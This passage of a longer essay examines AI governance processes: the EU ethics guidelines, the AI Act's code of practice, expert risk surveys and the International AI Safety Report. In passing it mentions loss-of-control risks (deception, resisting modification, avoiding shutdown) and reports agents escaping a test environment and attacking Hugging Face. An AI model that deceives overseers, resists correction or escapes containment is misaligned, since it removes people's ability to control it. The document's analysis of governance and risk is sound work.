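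According to Metzinger, the industry representatives then pushed to have the term erased from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the member who made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl both lost the dispute, but other evidence supports the sequence of events. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, noted that a leaked early draft had a section on "Red Lines for the application of AI", listing uses that should not happen on EU territory. When the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December, the heading had become "Critical concerns raised by AI".

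The items under the new heading were softer as well. Members warned that large-scale scoring of citizens endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when it breaches fundamental rights, but added that schools and driving-licence authorities already score people. They said citizens should "ideally" be able to opt out of such scoring when it was limited to one area of life. They noted that lethal autonomous weapons can reduce collateral damage, but supported the European Parliament's call for a legally binding common position. In an introductory note, they admitted that they had not agreed how worrying the items were, and asked the public for its views.

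More than 500 comments arrived by the beginning of February 2019. The group had already removed the red lines, so the comments cannot have caused their removal. The public was invited to comment on a list of concerns, and only readers of the leaked version would have known that some members had wanted prohibitions.

In the final text of April 2019, the group moved the critical concerns from the first chapter, on ethical purpose, to a last section of examples, alongside the opportunities AI offers. But Metzinger's complaint that nothing non-negotiable remained is too strong, because the group had responded to comments by adding a section on trade-offs. That section states that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that a system should not go ahead in its existing form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged the point in slides for a European Parliament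 panel in March, where he also called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger (2019)).

In practice, the rules differ in who applies them. Anyone who finds a government scoring citizens can tell that it has broken a ban on the practice, but a rule against unacceptable trade-offs leaves developers to judge their own trade-offs, and few will find them unacceptable.

### Long-term risks go into a footnote

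The December draft also had an item on "potential longer-term concerns", with the examples of artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents that form and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group argued that these might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, so Europe should keep them in mind and pay for research to reduce the uncertainty. In a note on the third example, it warned that a system that builds its own successors might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. The 2009 Asilomar panel had described a similar concern as one held by lay people.

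In the draft, members called the passage on long-term risks "highly controversial". Smuha reports that they argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. Nearly everyone accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but members could not agree whether general AI and artificial moral agents were such risks.

The final guidelines still advise readers to keep long-term concerns in mind, although Klöver and Fanta write that the passage disappeared. The examples appear only in a footnote, which explains that some members took them seriously while many others thought them unrealistic. The footnote records disagreement more fairly than anything the 2009 panel published, but it gives no numbers for either view.

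Industry does not seem to have been the main force behind this change. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, an academic who works on AI ethics, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in, though the article quotes neither of them. Smuha also says that members often did not divide by sector on the most disputed questions, including general AI. Bergmann, for example, worked for a company and helped draw up the red lines. Halving the number of industry seats might have saved the red lines, but it could easily have given the passage on general AI more opponents.

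The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not a member of the expert group, worked with Metzinger on some text for the guidelines late in the drafting. None of it reached the final version, as he recounts in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

### What the consensus rule did

When the guidelines came out, Metzinger published an op-ed, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. He used "ethics washing" to mean that companies, and sometimes governments, prolong ethical debate to delay or prevent binding laws. He also thought the guidelines' central idea of "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, not machines (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints the passage).

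Smuha answers the charge of industry control by pointing to the rules of procedure. The group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, including Metzinger. She thinks critics who dislike voluntary guidelines should complain to the Commission, which had asked for them. In a second report, published in June 2019, the group called for exploring binding rules for the critical concerns and considering mandatory audits for systems that significantly affect people's lives.

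The first part of this defence is weaker than it looks. A consensus rule stops anyone from forcing a sentence into the text, but it also lets a minority keep one out, as the 90 per cent rule did at Asilomar in 2017. Members who wanted firm prohibitions needed everybody's agreement, so opponents could block them by withholding theirs, and the rest had to choose between a weaker text and no text. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but industry held half the seats, so Metzinger had little hope of winning one.

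Her point about dissent is better. A signed dissent would have been attached to a document that ministries and companies would read for years, whereas an op-ed is soon forgotten. Metzinger may have thought a good text with his name on it was worth more than a protest, which is consistent with his calling the guidelines the best in the world. But his signature let the Commission present them as unanimous, although the first page warned that not every member agreed with every statement.

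Some criticism did change the text. Commenters complained that the draft blurred the line between ethics and law, so a small team of lawyers revised it to make obedience to the law a separate requirement. After others objected that one cannot trust a machine, the group added a paragraph explaining that it also meant trust in the people and organisations around a system. It also published a summary of the main comments and what it had done about them. Some of the pressure was for less caution. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, thought the draft too negative and warned that it might encourage "alarmists to delay progress".

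### Nearly a thousand participants and thirteen chairs

In April 2020, Metzinger and another ethicist from the group complained that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its first policy paper on regulating AI (Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*). But some of the red lines returned in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans some social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. It also requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons. The expert group may deserve some of the credit for the bans, though campaigners and members of Parliament were also pressing for them.

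The Act also covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies that provide the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", those large enough to affect the whole European market or society. Legislators left the details to a code of practice. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it is obeying the law, while one that refuses must show this another way.

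The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting at an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly a thousand participants had registered, including model providers, other companies, academics and civil society organisations. They joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran the groups. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

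The participants could comment on drafts and speak at meetings, but they had no vote. The chairs wrote the text and decided which comments to accept. This avoided the problem that had caused the red lines to fail, because companies could not block a sentence by withholding their consent. But civil society organisations had no such power either, so participants could change the text only by persuading the chairs.

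Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticized this arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They argued that large companies could discuss the text with the people writing it, while most other participants had to type questions into an online tool and hope that enough people voted for them.

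The AI Office defended this by saying that providers would have to carry out the measures, and it promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. The Act also treats the two groups differently. It lets the Office invite providers and national authorities to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and other companies may "support the process". The unequal treatment was therefore lawful and open, but it is harder to justify as fair. The companies' engineers may be the only people who know whether a test is feasible, but they have no special knowledge of which harms Europeans ought to worry about, and the workshops could have been limited to questions of feasibility.

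### Which risks made the list

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The list of systemic risks that every signatory must assess was among the most disputed parts.

In the first draft, the chairs listed cyberattacks, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By the third draft, the compulsory list had four risks: cyberattacks, those weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination had moved to an optional list of risks for companies to consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights.

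Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. They said that using a code to narrow a law agreed by elected legislators was "dangerous" and "undemocratic". Civil society organisations made the same complaint. The critics got part of what they wanted in the final code. The compulsory list still has the same four risks, but signatories must also search for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

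The chairs could have kept discrimination on the compulsory list without stretching the Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and a recital, part of the preamble that explains the Act's purpose, mentions both harmful discrimination and problems of control. One argument for demoting discrimination is that the same definition limits systemic risks to those specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Hardly anyone fears losing control of a crude program, but a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate as effectively as an advanced one.

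Loss of control, by contrast, gained prominence between the two texts. In 2019 its nearest equivalent ended up in a footnote. In the 2025 code it became one of four dangers that signatories must always assess, and its definition included deception, resistance to being modified, and models that create or improve other models. Bengio's presence may have helped, since he had warned of the danger for years. Progress in AI surely helped too, since a legislator who found self-improving machines far-fetched in 2019 had more reason to take them seriously after using the models of 2024.

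The drafts show what changed but not who persuaded the chairs. Model providers wanted a lighter code throughout, and a shorter compulsory list suited them. On other points, they got much less than they asked for. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had complained in February 2025 that the code would impose unworkable requirements, and companies particularly disliked compulsory testing by outsiders. The final code still requires independent external evaluation of models with systemic risk, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

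### Who signed, and what the Commission can now enforce

About two dozen companies had signed the code when the Commission published its list on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

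The duties began to apply the next day, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to providers that did not sign the code.

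The Commission has appointed a panel of independent experts who alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models. A separate advisory forum provides views from industry, civil society and academia. A warning from the expert panel could have more influence than 500 comments on a draft, because it goes to an official who can act on it.

### Admission and influence

People who can attend meetings, see drafts and speak have access, but they have influence only if the text would have been different without them. Metzinger had extensive access. He was a member, he attended the meetings, and the group asked him to draft the section he cared about, but industry still got the red lines deleted.

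Participants in both processes drew much of their influence from what they could withhold. The guidelines depended on companies adopting them voluntarily, so a walkout by industry would have left the Commission with guidelines that nobody used. If the reports are right, Floridi and Dignum had only their reputations as leverage, which was enough because losing two well-known ethicists would have embarrassed an ethics group. Metzinger could have made a similar threat over the red lines. A consumer organisation can also walk out, but officials can usually replace it with another.

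The AI Act weakened this kind of leverage without removing it. The Commission wanted signatures, and the code would have failed if every large developer had rejected it, so the chairs had a reason to listen to providers. But Meta, which refused to sign, is still bound by the Act. A company that rejects the code must satisfy the regulator without an agreed method of doing so, whereas it would lose nothing by rejecting a purely voluntary text.

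A list of risks may get shorter after a series of private workshops because participants exerted influence, because a good argument convinced the chairs, or because the chairs already held that view. An unchanged text does not prove that nobody listened. To distinguish these cases, the drafters would need to publish the substantive proposals, who made each one, and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The expert group's 2019 summary of public comments was a step towards this, but it covered the consultation after December, when the decision on the red lines had already been made.

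## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

A survey avoids the problem Metzinger had in the European expert group. Respondents answer separately, so nobody can veto a sentence, and a minority view appears in the results even if the majority dislikes it. But the organisers still choose whom to ask and how to word the questions, and most of the people they ask don't reply.

### Who counts as an expert

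Nobody is formally qualified to predict whether AI will destroy humanity, so organisers select people by criteria they can check, such as publications, jobs or records of accurate forecasts.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, chooses participants for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI by their publications. It writes to every author it can reach from the previous year's papers at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and in the journal JMLR. Before 2023 it used only NeurIPS and ICML. This rule gives the organisers little room to favour people they agree with, whereas the Asilomar organisers had a great deal. But it selects for skill at machine learning, not for knowledge of risk or skill at forecasting. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, one commenter found it hard to imagine that such a broad group were all experts.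 Another replied that the word "expert" was never meant to imply expertise about risk. That is a fair defence of the survey, but it does not justify headlines about what "experts" believe.

The rule also misses many of the people who build the most capable models, because their employers publish less and less at these venues (Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026)). Palisade Research, a nonprofit, approached such people directly and by autumn 2026 had released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were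 more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are useful for their arguments, but an average of the estimates would not reliably represent the views of lab employees as a whole.

MIT's AI Risk Initiative and MIT FutureTech defined expertise more broadly. Their panel of 272 people from 37 countries included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. They used the Delphi method, in which members answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 (IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). This result can't be compared directly with the far less alarming figures from AI Impacts, because a catastrophe here could mean losses of 100 billion dollars, whereas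 AI Impacts asks about human extinction or something comparably bad.

### The AI Impacts series

The newest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Respondents answered in December 2024, before the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

| Year of survey | Respondents analysed | Response rate | Even chance of machines beating people at every task | Median risk of extinction or similar |
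|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 risk figure comes from a slightly different question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. AI Impacts received replies from 2,052 people in 2024, then removed those it had invited by mistake.

The forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. In 2024 the second date was 2098, 56 years after the first. The software assigns respondents at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people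 answering. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

The question about risk has three versions. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version limits this to outcomes within 100 years, and the third to outcomes that result from people being unable to control AI. In 2023 the median answer was 10 per cent for the third version and 5 per cent for the other two. Loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen, so its probability should not be higher than the general one. Respondents probably gave a higher figure because naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

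The medians hide wide disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reanalyses the answers of the 1,321 researchers who got the general version in 2023. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that the average researcher gives 16 per cent or that the typical one gives 5. The paper also reports AI models' answers to the same question, and the middle 90 per cent of those fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Few people would take this closer agreement as evidence that the models' forecasts are more accurate.

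In the 2024 edition, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions of the question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 per cent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster (34 per cent), at its current speed (29 per cent) or more slowly (34 per cent) over the next five years.

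Researchers mention extinction much less when nobody prompts them. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about respondents' main concern, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and still name deepfakes first. But a politician could choose between them to claim that researchers are worried or that they are not.

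### When most people do not answer

Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, 15 per cent of them answer, and 40 per cent of those, or 60 people, hold some view. From the replies alone, the share of all 1,000 who hold it could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the 850 who did not answer hold it, to 91 per cent, if they all do. In the newest edition of the AI Impacts survey, the response rate was 10 per cent and 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so the range is from about 5 to 95 per cent.

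The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the hundred most cited people in AI in the early 2010s. In their invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". They especially urged people who thought the exercise futile to reply.

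The two extremes are very unlikely, because they require everyone who stayed silent to think alike. It is more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ between groups to make the result misleading. For a true share of 20 per cent to look like 40, people who hold the view must be about 2.7 times as likely to answer as people who don't. If 15 per cent of recipients respond overall, that means about 30 per cent of those who hold the view reply, compared with about 11 per cent of those who don't. Such a gap is possible if the invitation says the survey is about the end of the world, but less likely if recipients aren't told the subject.

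AI Impacts tried to keep invitees from knowing that its 2023 survey covered risk. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers wrote to each person individually, paid respondents 50 dollars and sent many reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few people quit when extinction came up. About 15 per cent of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction appeared only on the third.

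The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of people who did not answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the 2023 edition, states that most groups responded at similar rates. Women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who took their first degree in Asia answered at 84 per cent of the overall rate and gave higher risk estimates, so if anything this imbalance makes the published figure too low.

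Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is the most convincing check, because such people have hardly any reason to answer a survey in order to spread alarm. Only about 10 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

This check cannot detect people who did not respond because they think the whole topic is silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents might have refused because of their opinions, which in 2023 would have been 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 5 per cent, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers. AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile was also 5 per cent,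 so the headline median would not change even under this fairly pessimistic assumption.

These checks make the 2023 median credible as a description of the researchers invited. They don't automatically apply to the newest edition, which had a lower response rate. The median's rise from 5 to 10 per cent also exaggerates the change in answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small share of respondents change their answers or drop out. On the general question, the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

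### Putting opponents together

Surveys can show that people disagree, but participants can't respond to each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies prediction, has twice tested whether letting people argue would reduce their disagreement.

In the summer of 2022, Forecasting Research Institute staff ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

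After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups' estimates had hardly moved closer together. Who took part matters here as well, since about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

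FRI found that the form of the question mattered even more than who was asked. In a separate experiment, Karger and colleagues gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' extinction estimates were almost six orders of magnitude lower than the others'. AI Impacts sensibly replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. It also notes that the effect has been seen only once. Even so, the result should make anyone hesitate before using such a number in a cost-benefit calculation.

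The second attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried participants, who were all domain experts. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

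The adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI risk and sceptics barely changed either group's views. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, presents the work as a study of the method's limits.

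Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. This is not the same as escaping shutdown, but it is closer than most sceptics would have predicted in 2023. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

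Part of the dispute was about timing. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, was 30 per cent, and the worried group's was 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) treats this as one of the study's most thought-provoking results. The groups still disagreed about how soon AI could outdo people at everything, whether such systems would pursue goals that conflict with ours, and who has the burden of proof. The sceptics thought a claim as drastic as extinction this century needed far stronger evidence than they had seen. The worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous enough to reverse that burden.

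### Does familiarity explain the disagreement?

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics have not read the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI professionals, gives this some support. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Omohundro's warning that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. They tended to see AI as a tool people can control, while the others saw it as an agent that might escape control.

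Causation could run in either direction, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. AI Impacts found only a weak relationship in its larger sample, where respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. The adversarial collaboration is better evidence on cause, though it involved very few people. It gave sceptics the arguments and 80 hours to consider them, and they stayed sceptical. Ignorance may explain why some researchers have never considered the danger, but not why informed people's estimates still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

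The effect of discipline is harder to separate from that of other factors. In the MIT study, members scored only the risks they had expertise in, but everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity, possibly because specialists and outsiders see the same risk differently. No more than 27 per cent of the panel chose any one concern, so calling any of them the experts' priority would be misleading. AAAI's 2025 survey, which reached more researchers from the symbolic tradition, also suggests that researchers' training affects their opinions, at least about how AI will progress.

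### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, but the 2022 tournament also included questions about the next few years. In September 2025, FRI compared those forecasts with events. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems achieved on a set of benchmarks. The experts did better, at about 25 per cent, but also expected much slower progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent probability, and the experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

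This weakens the sceptics' case where it relied on slow progress, and counts against treating a track record in political forecasting as a guide to forecasting AI. It does not show that the experts were right about extinction, because a sceptic can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it.

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025 with about 340 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 FRI asked them when an AI model would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).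 On this question, at least, the superforecasters have gone from expecting slower progress than the experts to expecting faster progress.

The panel has also had trouble with wording. FRI asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23 per cent, which FRI first reported as the probability of the scenario. But a member who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid. Because FRI had published the exact question, a reader was able to find the mistake and point it out. FRI then corrected its report, as comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record.

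### Experts and the public

The best-known comparison of expert and public views is the Pew Research Center's 2025 study of the United States. Fifty-six per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of adults, as Portfolio notes. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences and included only those living in the United States.

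People who have made a career of AI are likely to think well of it, so part of the gap may reflect their choice of profession rather than their knowledge. The make-up of the sample also contributed, because most of the field is male and 63 per cent of the male experts expected a positive effect, compared with 36 per cent of the women. A panel with equal numbers of men and women would have given about 50 per cent, still far above the public. Experts and the public held similar views on regulation, with 56 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of adults worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

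The public seems to expect less of AI than experts do, but to fear it more. On FRI's panel, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of forecasts. Yet in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Only 26 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25 per cent or more. The comparison is rough, because the questions differ and "somewhat likely" is vague. Polls of this kind also record first reactions, which may change when people have time to study and discuss the subject.

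### What a survey can claim to represent

Some survey findings hold however many people don't respond. In the newest AI Impacts survey, about 760 researchers with papers at leading venues gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. Their answers refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, whatever the other 18,000 think. Being able to show this is a good reason to run the survey, and Grace gives it as one of her main ones.

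A claim about the share of experts who hold a view requires a representative sample. "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more" is justified only for researchers who recently published at six venues, and only if those who replied resemble those who did not. The 2023 checks make that assumption reasonable for academic machine learning. There is no comparable evidence for extending it to staff at the leading AI companies, to experts in general, or to smaller polls such as the one Cybernews ran in October 2026. Almost 40 per cent of the 103 researchers in that poll wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). Even if they were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way.

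The claim that the risk itself is 10 per cent would need evidence that researchers are good at estimating such things. Their answers change with the wording of the question, and the tournament's AI experts underestimated progress even over three years. Grace herself recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and a reason for more serious study.

Surveys also give respondents very little influence. AI Impacts has tested its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answered, but someone who believes the questions are wrong can only write a comment or decline. In 2024 it added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. A committee would have to decide whether to answer that objection, but the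 survey's results include these two people only among the 90 per cent who did not reply.

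## The International AI Safety Report

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report can argue over a draft, whereas people who answer a survey have no say in what its organisers conclude. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, has the final word on the text. He and his team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Each summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it creates and how developers might reduce them.

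### Who came to Bletchley Park

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. UKTN (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, expected about 100 attendees, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". He said that only companies "building the most powerful models" would get places, so that others could scrutinise them properly.

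The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 foreign governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups, and 40 companies and industry bodies. Alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Tencent, the final selection included organisations that were not building the most powerful models, such as the chip designer ARM, the defence company Helsing and the trade association techUK.

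Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI, coordinated the letter. The signatories also objected that the agenda dwelt on remote existential risks while algorithms were already getting people sacked or unfairly profiled for loans. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, called the guest list "far from inclusive".

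The list includes no trade unions, so the complaint about workers was justified. The complaint about critics was only partly right. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices", but the list included two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI systems. The letter's description of civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" is more accurate. Campaigners held their own events around the summit, and a citizens' panel met at about the same time.

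The countries at the summit agreed to support a scientific report, and the British government gave each country it had invited a place on the report's advisory panel. Thirty countries have had a place, which leaves out more than 160 members of the United Nations, although the European Union's nominee represents some of them. The invitation list for a two-day diplomatic meeting therefore still determines which governments can comment on drafts.

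### Who writes and who comments

The rules for producing the International AI Safety Report are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a list of 33 short principles and procedures. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. He decides its scope, picks the writers, appoints senior advisers to guide them and has the final say on the wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees from governments and international bodies, meets at least twice during work on each report and comments on drafts.

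A secretariat handles administration, advises the chair on whom to recruit and collates the panel's comments. Its staff come from the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) says it has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for the report.

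To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio took no input from private companies for the interim report, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). Governments could still nominate people from companies to the panel, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. In a note at the end of the report, Bengio also acknowledged that he had consulted only a "very limited set" of civil society organisations. The UK government nevertheless described the approach as "deliberately inclusive" of different views.

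Bengio kept his promise to hear from more people. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 30 reviewers from civil society and 18 from industry, including reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the 33 writers worked for a company that builds leading models. Developers could therefore point out technical mistakes without writing the report, which is a sensible way to use their knowledge.

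The civil society organisations on the list are less independent than its length suggests. Five of the 30, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, also employed one of the writers. A sixth, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. No trade union reviewed the draft, and Mozilla was the only reviewer among the organisations that Cantwell-Corn names as signatories of the 2023 letter.

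The writers use reviewers' comments "where appropriate". The 2024 rules don't require them to publish the comments or their replies, so readers know that Meta and Mozilla reviewed the 2026 draft but not what either wanted to change.

### The right to have a disagreement noted

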